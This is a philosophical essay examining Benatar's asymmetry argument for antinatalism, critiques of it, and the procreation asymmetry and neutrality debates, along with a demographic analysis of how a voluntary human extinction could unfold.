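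Benatar argues that never existing is better than any life that contains some pain, however much pleasure it also contains. Suppose a woman's life would contain 1 unit of pain and 1,000 units of pleasure. On his view, never existing is better with respect to pain, because it avoids the 1 unit. Existing is not better with respect to pleasure, because the absence of 1,000 units is not worse than their presence. So never existing has one advantage and existing has none, and a million units of pleasure would make no difference. The only exception is a life with no pain at all, which Benatar regards as neither better nor worse than never existing. Most people would instead subtract the woman's pain from her pleasure and conclude that her life was well worth having. Benatar thinks this answers the wrong question, because it considers only the case in which she exists.

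Benatar accepts that the harm might be tiny. Starting a blissful life that contained a single pin-prick would still be a harm, but a minor one, and if all lives were like that, the benefits to parents and other people would easily outweigh it. The table is meant to show only that coming into existence is a harm, not how great the harm is.

A critic might put a number in every box. The woman's existence is then worth 1,000 − 1 = 999. Her never existing is worth 1, for the absent pain, plus 0 for the absent pleasure. By this method, existence is better whenever a life contains more than twice as much pleasure as pain.

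Benatar replies with an analogy about two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly. Healthy lacks the capacity for quick recovery but never falls ill. Suppose Sick's quick recovery spares him three days of illness for every day he is ill. By the critic's method, Sick scores 3 − 1 = 2, while Healthy scores 1 for the illness he avoids and 0 for the capacity he lacks. Sick therefore scores higher, even though it is surely better to be Healthy.

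The analogy is less persuasive than it first seems, because quick recovery is valuable only as a remedy for illness, so Healthy has no use for it, whereas pleasure is not just a remedy for pain. Benatar anticipates this objection and replies that an existing person who lacked something good in itself would always be deprived of it, so a comparison between two existing people has to use something that is good only as a means. This explains why he cannot offer a closer analogy, but the difference between quick recovery and pleasure remains. He also says that he doesn't need the analogy, because he has already supported the asymmetry in another way.

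### Empty planets

That support comes from four judgments, which Benatar thinks most people share and his asymmetry explains:

1. We have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones. (This is the procreation asymmetry.)
2. It is strange to have a child for that child's own benefit, but not strange to avoid having a child because it would suffer.
3. We can regret creating a miserable child for the child's sake, but we cannot regret failing to create a happy child for the sake of someone who never existed.
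4. We are sad for people who suffer in distant places, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island or on Mars.

The fourth judgment compares actual suffering with absent happiness. A fairer test would compare the absence of happy Martians with the absence of miserable ones, and few people rejoice that nobody is in agony on Mars. Benatar replies that joy is the wrong test, since people who regret distant suffering are not usually deeply sad about it either. He asks instead whether the absence of suffering is welcome, and he thinks it is. But if such a mild reaction is enough to make absent pain good, someone could say just as mildly that it is a pity Mars has no happy inhabitants.

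In *A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, Yoshizawa (2021) finds a different gap in the argument. The four judgments are about whole lives, but Benatar explains them with claims about parts of lives, such as individual pains and pleasures. A duty not to create someone whose life would be miserable does not obviously imply that one headache counts against creating someone whose life would be wonderful. The woman with 1 unit of pain and 1,000 of pleasure is not miserable, so people can accept all four judgments without thinking that her birth harmed her.

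### Treating pain and pleasure alike

It is also unclear how the absence of pain can be good if there is no one for whom it is good. Benatar says we judge it by the interests of the person who would have existed. The woman would have had an interest in avoiding her 1 unit of pain, but also in enjoying her 1,000 units of pleasure, and Benatar needs a reason to count only the first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism*, Elizabeth Harman argues that Benatar confuses what is good impersonally with what is good for a person. Absent pain can be impersonally good, but then it seems absent pleasure can be impersonally bad.

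There are two ways to make the table symmetrical. One is to call absent pleasure "bad". Benatar rejects this because we would then have to regret, for the woman's sake, that she never existed. The other, which Thaddeus Metz defends, is to call absent pain "not bad" and absent pleasure "not good", which makes both neutral. The woman's life then scores 999 against 0 for never existing. Metz argues that, other things being equal, symmetrical principles are preferable to asymmetrical ones.

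Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, replies that Metz's labels do not explain the four judgments. If pleasure would be good and its absence is not good, he asks, shouldn't we regret the good that does not exist? He also says that Metz does not explain the judgment about distant suffering and empty planets. But Metz's table seems to provide an explanation, because something bad is happening to the people who suffer, while nothing good or bad is happening on Mars.

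David Boonin treats pain and pleasure symmetrically too, but adds the principle that, other things being equal, it is wrong to act in a way that makes things worse for someone who actually exists as a result. Creating a miserable child breaks this principle, but declining to create a happy child does not, because there is no actual child for whom things are worse. Benatar replies that this explains only the judgment about duties, since the other three are about reasons, regret and sadness. He adds that we could equally adopt a principle against failing to make things *better* for someone who would actually exist as a result. That principle would require people to create happy children, so Boonin has to explain why we should prefer his.

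Benatar makes a similar complaint about Rivka Weinberg's point, which Finneron-Burns also uses, that never existing cannot set back anyone's interests. If we create a happy person, we advance that person's interests, and Benatar thinks Weinberg has no reason to ignore this. If he is right, people who deny that the absence of happy lives is a loss need something like his asymmetry to support that denial. That would be awkward for an equivalence theorist, because his asymmetry makes the absence of future suffering an improvement and so makes *L* negative.

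Harman's own explanation is that our reasons not to cause suffering are stronger than our reasons to cause happiness. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds this unsatisfying because we have a much stronger reason to give an existing person decades of happiness than to create a new person who would enjoy the same. Both acts cause happiness, so the difference between causing suffering and causing happiness doesn't explain why our reason for the first is stronger.

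Bradley, in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, objects to the argument's logic. According to the encyclopedia and Draper, he argues that calling something good implies that it is better than its absence, or at least better than something neutral. Benatar calls pleasure good but denies that it is better than the absence of pleasure in someone who never exists. Benatar replies that pleasure is better than its absence only if that absence deprives someone.

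In reply to a related objection from Skott Brill, Benatar accepts that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure, but not that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have pleasure. To make the second claim look silly, he imagines creatures called "shmersons", who would get a lot of pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. It hardly seems a loss that there are no shmersons. But the example is persuasive largely because the pleasure is trivial. If shmersons would instead have loved one another and written music, their absence would be harder to dismiss.

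### Accepting the asymmetry without the conclusion

Draper agrees with Benatar's four evaluations but denies that they make it better never to exist. In her view, pain is bad whether or not the person who would feel it ever exists, while pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time. So the standards for judging a life depend on whether anyone lives it.

In the same example, the woman's life would contain 1 unit of pain and 1,000 of pleasure. Existing is better, by 999 to 0, according to the standards that apply if she exists. Never existing is better, by 0 to −1, according to the standards that apply if she never exists, because her pleasure then has no value but her pain would still be bad. Benatar reaches his conclusion by using only the standard common to both scenarios, the one for pain. Draper thinks that neither set of standards should take priority, and that existing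 and never existing are therefore incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. She prefers this approach mainly because it fits the common-sense belief that someone with a very good life would not have been better off never existing. Benatar rejects that belief, so he may not be persuaded, but the approach shows that someone can accept his table without accepting his conclusion.

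In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) reaches a similar verdict for a different reason. He argues that Benatar misunderstands what it means for adding a good life to be neutral. A neutral addition may be able to absorb the bad things in that life, so that they need not count against it.

If every future life would be good on balance, Draper's approach gives us no reason to call *L* negative. *L* would have no value, as on the version of the equivalence view that treats different populations as incomparable. But both sets of standards favour never existing over a life with 1,000 units of pain and 1 of pleasure.

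Even if Benatar is right that life harms everyone who lives it, it does not follow that the world would be better without people. As Draper notes, Benatar's asymmetry argument is about what is better or worse for the person created, not about whether her life makes the world better. Someone could accept the argument and still think, as Frick does, that humanity has a value of its own. In his discussion of population, Benatar suggests comparing worlds by how much unhappiness they contain, which makes the ideal number of people zero. He defends this by saying that happiness is valuable because it is good for people, and that people do not get their value from adding happiness. But Frick can agree with that, because he does not value humanity as a means of producing happiness.

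### Are ordinary lives bad?

Benatar also argues, independently of his table, that even the best lives contain much more bad than people realise. Someone who adds up pleasure and pain in the ordinary way would reach a negative *L* if the average future life were bad on balance.

Most people say they are glad to be alive, but Benatar thinks their judgment is unreliable. The encyclopedia describes three causes of error. People remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect the future to go better than it will. They adapt to misfortune, so their opinion of their lives recovers even if their circumstances don't improve. They also often judge their lives by comparing them with other people's, which shows little about how good any of those lives are.

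These tendencies show that people can misjudge how good their lives are, but not that they mistake bad lives for good ones. Adaptation is a particularly doubtful source of error. If a man who has lost a leg is as cheerful as before, his life is as good as before on any theory that measures welfare by how people feel. David DeGrazia suggests that people's gladness is itself evidence that their lives are good, and Harman argues that loving relationships can outweigh minor harms such as hunger and tiredness. Benatar replies that the amount of pain matters as well as the balance of pleasure and pain, and that beyond some threshold no amount of pleasure can compensate for the pain. This is more plausible for people who endure terrible agony than for everyone.

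Hallich (2022), in *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry*, defends the asymmetry with qualifications, but points out that it doesn't settle whether coming into existence is a minor or a grave harm. Magnusson (2019) argues that the asymmetry is unnecessary because Benatar's case depends entirely on the poor quality of lives.

The asymmetry might still be decisive in an ideal voluntary ending. Benatar allowed that benefits to parents and others could outweigh the harm of a pin-prick, but here no one wants to be a parent. Suppose Sagan's 500 trillion future people would each have 1 unit of pain and 1,000 of pleasure. If we add up the harms in Benatar's table, the 500 trillion units of pain count against continuing, but the 500,000 trillion units of pleasure don't count in its favor. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has a reason to doubt the asymmetry, however bad they think actual lives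 are.

### Other routes to the same conclusion

Pessimism about human life is much older than Benatar. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, trace it to the ancient Greek story of Silenus, who told King Midas that it is best for humans not to be born. A modern pessimist, Sauchelli (2025), argues that if human existence is bad overall for humans because of a form of evil it causes, we have a collective duty to end procreation. He adds that ending procreation must not produce more of the same evil, so a pessimist may have to reject an ending that made the last generations wretched.

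Häyry and Sukenick defend voluntary extinction but reject Benatar's arguments, calling his quality-of-life argument "unconvincing" and the asymmetry "incomprehensible". They think that human life has no higher purpose, and that people can find meaning in having children only because their upbringing taught them to want this before they could form their own ideas of a good life. On their view, parents who pass this attitude on manipulate their children and corrupt themselves. The obvious reply is that parents could raise children without pressing them to become parents. The argument also concerns whether procreation is wrong, so it does not by itself show that an empty world would be better. Häyry and Sukenick offer it only to people who share their premises.

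Others give priority to preventing suffering. According to negative utilitarianism, we should minimise suffering, and a world without sentient beings would contain none. Knutsson praises a theory by Wolf that ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and uses other values only to break ties. It ranks an empty world above one with a trillion happy people and a single miserable person. People who reject that result can still think that preventing severe misery matters more than creating happiness, but they then have to say how much more.

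Vinding (2022), who devised the Center for Reducing Suffering's world of peaceful childlessness, adds a button that would force its inhabitants to have children. In a harsher version, it would also make them suffer intensely for much of their lives. If creating happy people is important enough, pressing the button seems right, even though everyone alive opposes it. Vinding concludes that if pressing it would be wrong, creating happy people cannot matter very much. This is a serious dilemma for utilitarians, but others can object that the button violates rights, as any forced parenthood would. Someone who agrees with Vinding can also hold that the absence of happy lives is little or no loss without concluding that extinction would be an improvement.

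Knutsson (2022) calls extinction "less bad than continued existence" and distinguishes this from calling it good. He defends only ordinary activities, such as arguing that governments should spend less on colonising space and more on preventing violence today.

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which the American activist Les Knight founded in 1991, bases its case mainly on the environment. Knight thinks humans destroy habitats and drive other species extinct, and that even if they learned to live sustainably, they could later stop doing so. He asks people to stop having children, and says this would also prevent human suffering.

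An essay on the ideas website IAI suggests that the strongest reason to worry about species dying out is the harm to individual animals in the process, not the loss of diversity. On that view, humanity's absence would be better only if animals suffered less without us, and many would still starve or be eaten even without farms and poachers. Knight and Benatar would also disagree about which animals should remain. Knight values a tiger above Shakespeare's plays and would presumably be glad to see more tigers. Benatar's asymmetry applies to every sentient being, so he must count each tiger's birth as a harm to the tiger.

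### Dying out and killing

Benatar distinguishes two ways a species can go extinct. In dying-extinction, its members live out their lives and leave no successors. In killing-extinction, something or someone kills them until none are left. He defends dying-extinction but objects to killing-extinction because it cuts lives short and because people who carried it out would wrong their victims.

In Benatar's table, absent pleasure is "not bad" only if its absence deprives no one, and a woman who already exists would be deprived of whatever pleasure she still had to come. Benatar therefore distinguishes a life worth *starting* from a life worth *continuing*. A life has to be much worse to be not worth continuing than to be not worth starting, so someone can regret having been born and still have good reason to live. Critics have accused Benatar of being committed to recommending suicide or the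 killing of the whole species, but Draper finds his replies persuasive. Benatar also holds that the law should not require contraception or abortion, even though he thinks morality does.

Other pro-extinctionists accept the same limit in different ways, though a few writers would accept force. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement rejects coercion, and its slogan is "May we live long and die out". Knutsson's defence of moderate acts does not extend to killing. A negative utilitarian who counts only suffering has more trouble justifying that limit because, like an equivalence theorist who follows Epicurus, she cannot say that a painless killing is bad for its victim.

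Benatar concedes that the last people may suffer a great deal even in a dying-extinction. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that he treats them as a single group rather than as people with very unequal resources.

### Ending births without ending humanity

Torres (2020) argues in *Can anti-natalists oppose human extinction?* that a person can oppose procreation and still want humanity to survive. If technology allowed the members of a final generation to live indefinitely, they could stop having children without dying out. Torres calls this position no-extinction anti-natalism. One difficulty is that such technology does not exist yet, so someone may have to keep having children until it does. Another is that if a person could survive only by having her mind uploaded to a computer, the uploaded mind might not be the same person.

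Very long lives would probably only delay extinction. Suppose nobody aged, but each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. A population of 8 billion that had no children would halve about every 6,900 years and be down to one person after roughly 230,000 years. To last longer, people would have to make fatal accidents much rarer or start having children again.

Benatar's asymmetry counts against creating new people, not against people existing, so it gives him no reason to object to these long lives if they remain worth continuing. If he is right, an end to births would be an improvement, and extinction would follow only because the people already alive cannot live forever.

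## Whether happy lives that never begin count as a loss

Benatar and the equivalence theorists disagree about suffering, but they agree that nobody loses anything when a happy person is never born. People who accept Sagan's sum think that such absences could add up to a loss far greater than the loss from any war. Whether *L* is zero, huge or negative depends largely on who is right. The answer most people would give is hard to state without contradiction.

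### What most people believe

Most people accept the procreation asymmetry, one of the four judgements Benatar uses to support his table. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, distinguishes two versions of it. On the version about reasons, we have a strong moral reason not to create a miserable life, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be happy. On the version about outcomes, which is the only one that bears directly on *L*, a miserable life makes the world worse, but a happy one doesn't make it better.

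Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, discusses a closely related idea, that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. He calls this the intuition of neutrality, shares it, and shows how much people rely on it. Many of the people saved by safer roads go on to have children, who have children of their own. Together, these descendants usually enjoy far more wellbeing than the people saved, yet Broome knew of no economist who counted them when valuing road safety. A shortage of resources doesn't explain this. If new people used up more than their lives were worth, the same would be true on average of the people already here, and we would have no reason to work so hard to keep them alive.

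Hardly anyone is neutral about a life full of suffering, and some people think an extremely good life improves the world. So Broome describes a neutral range of welfare levels, which may or may not have an upper limit.

According to Frick, anyone who defends the asymmetry has to explain two things. The first is why we have reason to do what is good for existing people, such as saving their lives, but not what would be good for a possible person. The second is why the fact that a life would be bad for a child counts against creating the child, while the fact that a life would be good for a child doesn't count in favour. Saying that a happy child who is never conceived misses nothing isn't enough, because a miserable child who is never conceived isn't spared anything either.

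### The non-identity problem

The equivalence theorist's argument began with the premise that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. Derek Parfit's non-identity problem challenges that premise. In Frick's version, a woman who has decided to have a child can conceive at one time and have X, who will be moderately happy, or at another and have a different child, Y, who will be very happy. Having Y would require no sacrifice from her, and almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to do so. But if she has X, nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. X has a good life and could not have had a better one, because without that choice X would never have existed.

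Frick compares her with a woman who is already pregnant with X and could have a simple procedure that would make the child very happy instead of moderately happy. Intuitively, the two women's reasons are about equally strong, although only the second woman's refusal would make someone worse off.

The problem also arises for whole generations, because large policies affect who will be born. One policy could leave the people of 2300 half as happy as the different people who would have lived under another policy. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, the first policy would not be worse.

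Some philosophers have tried to avoid such results by limiting whose welfare matters. David Heyd, in a passage that Frick quotes, gives moral standing only to the generation that is deciding whether to have children. That explains why nobody has to create a happy child, but it also removes any reason, for the child's sake, not to create a miserable one. Ben Bradley discusses, but does not endorse, the idea that everyone's misery counts but happiness counts only for people who will exist whatever we do. This captures both halves of the asymmetry. But the existence of both X and Y depends on what the woman does, so the idea gives her no reason to prefer Y.

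The non-identity problem is a strong objection to the premise in its strict form, since having X seems worse than having Y although it is worse for no one. It does not show that an empty world is worse than a populated one. The woman will have a child either way, whereas a voluntary ending leaves no one. An equivalence theorist can say that if there are going to be people, it is better for them to be happier, whoever they are, and that this is no reason to have people in the first place. Frick takes this view of welfare. He compares two outcomes, in which each position stands for a possible person and Ω means that the person never exists:

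P = (5, 3, Ω)

Q = (5, Ω, 5)

P and Q each contain two people. Q is better because its people are better off, even though its second person is not the same as P's. A voluntary ending is more like (5, Ω, Ω), and Q's being better than P does not make that outcome worse than either. So the equivalence theorist can handle the non-identity problem, but can no longer dismiss every supposed loss by asking whom it is bad for.

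### Why neutral cannot mean equally good

The natural reading of neutrality is that a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as one without her. Suppose Ann exists in any case, with a welfare of 5, and Bill might also exist.

| | Ann | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| No one added | 5 | Ω |
| Bill added at 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Bill added at 4 | 5 | 4 |

If adding Bill at welfare level 2 is exactly as good as adding no one, and so is adding him at level 4, then the two additions are equally good. But adding him at 4 is better for Bill and no worse for Ann, so it is the better addition. At most one welfare level can therefore be neutral in this sense. If that level is 2, adding Bill at 4 makes the world better and adding him at 1 makes it worse.

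The same argument applies to humanity's future. If "zero" means that the empty future and the populated one are equally good, *L* can't be zero for every happy future humanity might have.

### Greedy neutrality

Broome considers another way to understand neutrality. Sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they are not equally good either. His example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother, who desperately needed him, and leaving to fight for the Free French. The values at stake were so different that perhaps nobody could weigh them precisely. As with Handfield's incomparable histories, a small improvement to one option would not make it better than the other. If adding Bill is like this, adding him at 2 and adding him at 4 can both be neutral even though the second is better.

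Broome's objection is that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", meaning that a neutral change can cancel out a good or bad change that comes with it. Mogensen gives an example with small numbers, which also works for Ann and Bill:

| | Ann | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 5 | Ω |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, because the same two people have more welfare in total and share it equally. The unequal pair is not worse than Ann alone, because it only adds Bill, whose life is worth living. So the equal pair is not worse than Ann alone. Yet Ann is worse off in the equal pair, which is bad, and the only other difference is that Bill exists. His existence is supposed to be neutral, but it has cancelled out the harm to Ann.

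Broome applies this to global warming. He expected it to kill tens of millions of people, but it will also change how many people are born, and that change is likely to continue through later generations. If the change in population is neutral in the greedy way, it will probably cancel out the deaths, so global warming is not bad overall. Broome thinks this is absurd and gives up the intuition of neutrality, at least as a claim about goodness.

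Extinction changes the population far more than global warming does, so greedy neutrality causes even more trouble when we evaluate extinction. Suppose eight people are alive and 1,000 others would come after them.

| | Each of the 8 | Each of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 80 | 60 |
| Early death for the 8, no successors | 40 | Ω |
| Early death for the 8, very happy successors | 40 | 100 |

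The third outcome is better than survival if a gain of 40 for each of 1,000 people outweighs a loss of 40 for each of eight. But it differs from the second outcome only by adding 1,000 happy people, so if such additions are neutral, it is not better than the second. If survival were better than the second outcome, the third would be too, since it is better than survival. So the second outcome, an extinction in which everyone dies at half their natural age, would not be worse than survival.

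This is a serious problem for equivalence theorists, who hold that a violent extinction would be dreadful. They can still say that it would be bad for its victims and worse than a peaceful ending, since the same people exist in both cases, but not that the world would have been better if humanity had survived.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, argues that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality. Frick has more recently tried to avoid greediness by letting the ranking of two outcomes depend on which others are available. If someone could have chosen the equal pair, choosing the unequal pair is unjust to Bill, and this injustice makes the unequal pair worse than Ann existing alone. Frick can then say that the equal pair is also worse than Ann existing alone. Mogensen objects that all three outcomes might arise without anyone choosing them. It is hard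 to see why the equal pair should be worse than Ann existing alone if somebody brings it about, but not if it just happens.

Broome thinks there is a single neutral level of welfare, above which every new life makes the world better, but he doesn't claim to know where it is. He is therefore undecided, as Frick notes, about whether the absence of all those future lives would be good or bad, though he leans towards bad.

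### Ten miserable lives in a thousand

The lives in these examples have all been worth living, but any real future would include some that were not, which was the trouble with Narveson's early view of the flourishing society. Suppose that if humanity continues there will be 1,000 more people, of whom 990 will have a welfare of +50 and ten a welfare of −50. If every life counts, the future is worth

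990 × 50 − 10 × 50 = 49,500 − 500 = +49,000

and a voluntary ending would lose all of that. (Someone who agrees with Broome would subtract the neutral level from each of the 1,000 lives, so the ending would be a loss only if that level is below 49.) If misery counts but happiness doesn't, the future is worth

10 × (−50) = −500

and a voluntary ending would be an improvement. It would still be one if there were a million happy people for each miserable one. Nils Holtug used this sort of reasoning to argue that the asymmetry favours extinction, because among the billions of people who might be born a few would be miserable, while "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing".

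An equivalence theorist who accepts the asymmetry therefore seems to end up as a pro-extinctionist. She only has to admit that some future people will be miserable, and doesn't need Benatar's table or his claim that ordinary lives are worse than people think. According to McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, Christopher Belshaw goes further and argues that the reasons why the asymmetry is true also imply that it is wrong to create people whose lives would be worth living.

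### Narveson and actual people

In 1967 Narveson treated the misery of people like the ten as a reason not to create them, and his later view avoids the figure of −500 only by largely ignoring misery. Frick finds a different idea in Narveson's 1973 paper, that the only people whose welfare gives us reasons are those who actually live at some time, given what we do. This view, called actualism, explains the asymmetry in much the same way as Boonin's principle.

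Actualism also allows the 990 happy people to count. If humanity continues, they will be actual, and their happiness may make up for the misery of the ten. If humanity stops, none of the 1,000 will be actual, and nobody will have a complaint. So it seems humanity would be right to continue if it continued, and would do nothing wrong if it stopped. This doesn't help people who are still deciding, because whose welfare matters depends on what they decide.

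Frick describes a case in which actualism condemns whichever choice we make. Suppose we have to create either J, who will be in agony for 25 years, or K, who will be in agony for 50. Creating J is clearly the lesser evil. But if we create J, only J's agony counts, so we should have created K. If we create K, only K's agony counts, so we should have created J. Actualism also fails to explain why the woman should have Y instead of X, since if she has X, Y's greater happiness does not belong to any actual person.

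### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick thinks these theories should explain how welfare matters, rather than whose welfare matters. Utilitarians treat welfare as something to promote, which we can do either by making an existing person happier or by creating another happy person. But we don't treat other values this way. For example, nobody thinks we should create more people so that they can treat one another justly.

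Like Narveson, Frick compares having children with making promises. He adds that we do have a reason not to make a promise we will break. This makes sense if our reason to keep promises is conditional: if we make a promise, we should keep it. We can comply by keeping our promises or by not making any, and we fail only if we make one and break it. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) gives our reasons to make people happy the same form. A couple comply if they have a happy child or no child, but not if they have a miserable one.

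He also argues separately that we have no reason to create happy people. On his view, happiness matters because the people who have it matter, and they matter because of properties such as the ability to respond to reasons and choose their own ends. A woman who never exists has no properties, so it is no cause for moral concern that she isn't happy. If we had a reason to create her, failing to do so would be a cause for concern, so he concludes that we have no such reason.

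This explains well why nobody needs to mourn the 990 happy people if humanity stops. The last step is less secure, because a reason can favour an act without making it wrong not to do it. Pummer relies on a distinction of this kind in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, holding that the suffering in a possible life gives us a reason that can *require* us not to create it, while the happiness in it gives us a reason that can only *permit* us to create it. The happiness of the 990 might then justify continuing despite the misery of the ten, without making it wrong to stop. Most people already think something close to this about having children.

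Other critics doubt that Frick has explained the asymmetry. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find his account more plausible than earlier ones, but argue that it relies on a further asymmetry that he does not explain and that restates the original one in effect. Aaron (2022) argues that the proposed analogies with other moral reasons fail.

The analogy with promises also gives little help with the 1,000 future people. A doctor who books 1,000 appointments, knowing that she will have to cancel ten, seems justified because of the good she does for 990 patients who would have existed anyway. Humanity would fail to comply with Frick's conditional reason ten times if it continued and never if it stopped. Frick denies that his view leads to anti-natalism, but unless happy lives can offset miserable ones, he has only humanity's final value to weigh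 against the ten miserable lives.

### Why the asymmetry may not favour extinction

Mogensen explains how happy lives could offset miserable ones. Holtug reasons that if a few lives are bad and the others are neutral, all of them together are bad. This assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad, which Frick calls the decomposition principle. But the case of Ann and Bill gives anyone who believes in neutrality a strong reason to reject that principle. Broome saw greediness as a reason to give up neutrality, but Mogensen uses it to defend the asymmetry against Holtug.

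His argument also applies to the 1,000 people. Consider a modest future in which the same people each have a welfare of +1. All their lives are worth living, so if the asymmetry is true, an empty future is not better than this one. Compared with the modest future, the original future makes 990 of them better off by 49 each and ten worse off by 51 each, for a total gain of 48,510 and a total loss of 510. If the original future is therefore better than the modest one, an empty future can't be better than the original. Someone who thinks that no benefit to others could compensate for making ten lives miserable will deny that the original future is better, so she can't use Mogensen's argument against Holtug.

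Mogensen's objection to Benatar similarly relies on the one exception Benatar allows, a life without any pain. Mogensen imagines Davina, who might live for two periods with a welfare of 1 in each, or with 5 in the first and −1 in the second. The second life contains some suffering but seems better overall. If never existing were better than the second life, it would also be better than the painless first life, which Benatar denies.

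Mogensen's argument shows at most that extinction would not be *better* than continuing. It is harder to show that extinction would be worse, because greedy neutrality cancels out good things too. Suppose Bill's existence, at a welfare of 1, raises Ann's welfare from 5 to 6. It would be better if Ann and Bill each had 5, but if adding happy people is neutral, even that would not be better than Ann alone at 5. So Ann at 6 with Bill at 1 is not better than Ann alone at 5 either, even though Ann gains and nobody loses. In the same way, the neutral lives of the people who would have to exist to preserve humanity's final value might cancel out that value. This threatens Frick's attempt to combine the asymmetry with a further loss from extinction, even if every future life is happy.

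### What the premises imply for a voluntary ending

The argument depends on four premises, and accepting or rejecting any of them has a cost.

| Premise | If you accept it | If you reject it |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone | Humanity's absence is not bad, but it is also no worse to have X than Y | Humanity's absence could be bad, though you still need a reason to think that it is |
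| Adding a happy person is neutral | The missing happy lives are not a loss, but an empty future can't be exactly as good as every happy one | The missing lives are a loss if they would have been good enough, and so is each happy child a couple decides not to have |
| Adding a miserable person is bad | The ten miserable people count against continuing | An empty world is no better than one in which everyone is in agony |
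| A bad thing plus a neutral thing is bad | If you also accept the two premises above, a voluntary ending is better than almost any realistic future | A voluntary ending may be neither better nor worse than continuing, but the same may be true of a violent one |

Equivalence theorists who say that *L* is zero whatever the future holds have the most difficulty here. They can say at most that a voluntary ending would be *no worse* than continuing, and this commits them to greedy neutrality, which weakens their case against violent extinction. They might do better to adopt Broome's suggestion, at the end of his paper, that the intuition of neutrality is partly about responsibility. Perhaps a couple could make the world better by having a happy child, but do nothing wrong if they choose not to. Applied to everyone at once, this would allow an equivalence view about wrongness to be combined with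 a further-loss view about badness, as Finneron-Burns's contractualism also allows.

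## What a truly voluntary ending would require

In the thought experiment of an ideal voluntary ending, *G* is zero by stipulation. Anyone who applies the equivalence view to a real population has to ask whether people could stop having children without causing serious harm. That depends a good deal on how fast they stop.

### Two ways to run out of people

If births stopped everywhere tomorrow, then within 50 years hardly any woman would be young enough to have a child, so the decision would be final. After 65 years the youngest person alive would be 65, and after about 120 years the last people would die.

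Humanity could also dwindle. Suppose each generation is 0.7 times the size of the one before, which is roughly what happens if women have one and a half children each on average. If we treat the 8.2 billion people alive today as a single generation, the generation born *n* steps later has

8.2 billion × 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>

members. That is 6.5 million people after 20 generations, 185,000 after 30 and about 150 after 50. At 30 years per generation, the decline takes 1,500 years. By then the population has reached the lowest estimate of how many people a group needs to survive. On the highest estimate, 40,000, it becomes too small after a little over 1,000 years.

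| | Births stop at once | Each generation is 0.7 times the last |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the end | About 120 years | About 1,500 years |
| People born after it begins | None | About 19 billion |
| Who has to give up having children | Almost everyone | No one in particular |

In the slow decline, about 70 percent of the people affected are born after it has begun, and none of them ever has to choose extinction. Most couples have a child or two, and might be astonished to hear that they were helping to end humanity. The decline is voluntary in the sense that nobody is forced to do anything, but nobody has agreed to the result. In the same way, a village can lose its school because each family moves away for its own reasons, even if no one wanted it to close.

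### Who has to agree

An abrupt ending requires near-unanimous agreement. On the lowest estimate of how many people humanity needs to survive, humanity could avoid extinction if one person in 55 million refused to take part, provided that those who refused were young enough to have children and could find one another. An abrupt ending also depends on people too young to consent. About two billion people are under 15, and births will stay at zero only if practically all of them later make the same choice as today's adults.

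Dissenters could stop a slow decline too. Suppose one percent of people have four children per couple, and their descendants do the same, while everyone else's numbers shrink by 30 percent per generation. After five generations, or 150 years, the newest generation has 2.6 billion people from large families and 1.4 billion others. So the decline can last for 1,500 years only if people from large families keep choosing to have fewer children, or if somebody stops them from having so many, which would make the ending involuntary.

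By the end, the freedom to have children might not be worth much. When only 200 people remain, a couple can still have children, but those children will have few potential partners, and the couple will have little prospect of grandchildren. If everyone else was entitled to refuse to have children, nobody has wronged this couple. But they have still lost something they badly wanted, and an equivalence theorist has to count their disappointment in *G*.

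She also has to count the disappointment of people who want *others* to have children. A woman of 70, or a man who never wanted to be a father, may care a great deal whether anyone comes after them. Their wish probably gives them no veto on the contractualist argument, but the outcome can still hurt them.

That leaves the 19 billion people born during the slow decline, whom nobody consulted. Most of them have little to complain about on this score. Unlike Finneron-Burns's infertile generation, they can have children, and for the first thousand years they could reverse the decline if enough of them wanted to. Only people born after the population has become too small inherit an ending that they can't undo. If the limit is 40,000, there are about 100,000 of these people, or one in every 185,000 of those born during the decline. (All this assumes that nobody has manipulated people into their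 choices.)

### Growing old last

Benatar points out that the last generation would have no younger people to grow crops, keep order, run hospitals or bury the dead. But he isn't sure that the last people would suffer more than a great many people in every generation already do.

The trouble could start well before the youngest people grew old. Scheffler (2012) describes in *The Afterlife* how the youngest, knowing that no one will support them later, may be less willing to support their elders, who may then be less willing to support their own elders. The burdens would also fall unevenly, an objection raised in Quillette. For example, a rich country could recruit nurses from a poor one, whose own old people would then go without them.

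A slow decline is easier to live through. For every 70 people in one generation there are 100 in their parents' generation, so there are more old people to support than in a stable population, but this ratio stays the same for centuries. Benatar distinguishes the effects of this ratio from what happens when a population falls below some absolute threshold. In his example, Adam and Eve have no children and Adam dies first. Eve is worse off because she has no human company, not because the population has fallen by half. A hospital or an electricity grid needs many more people than companionship does, so a shrinking population would lose those first. A population of six million might manage a 30 percent fall that might ruin a population of 600.

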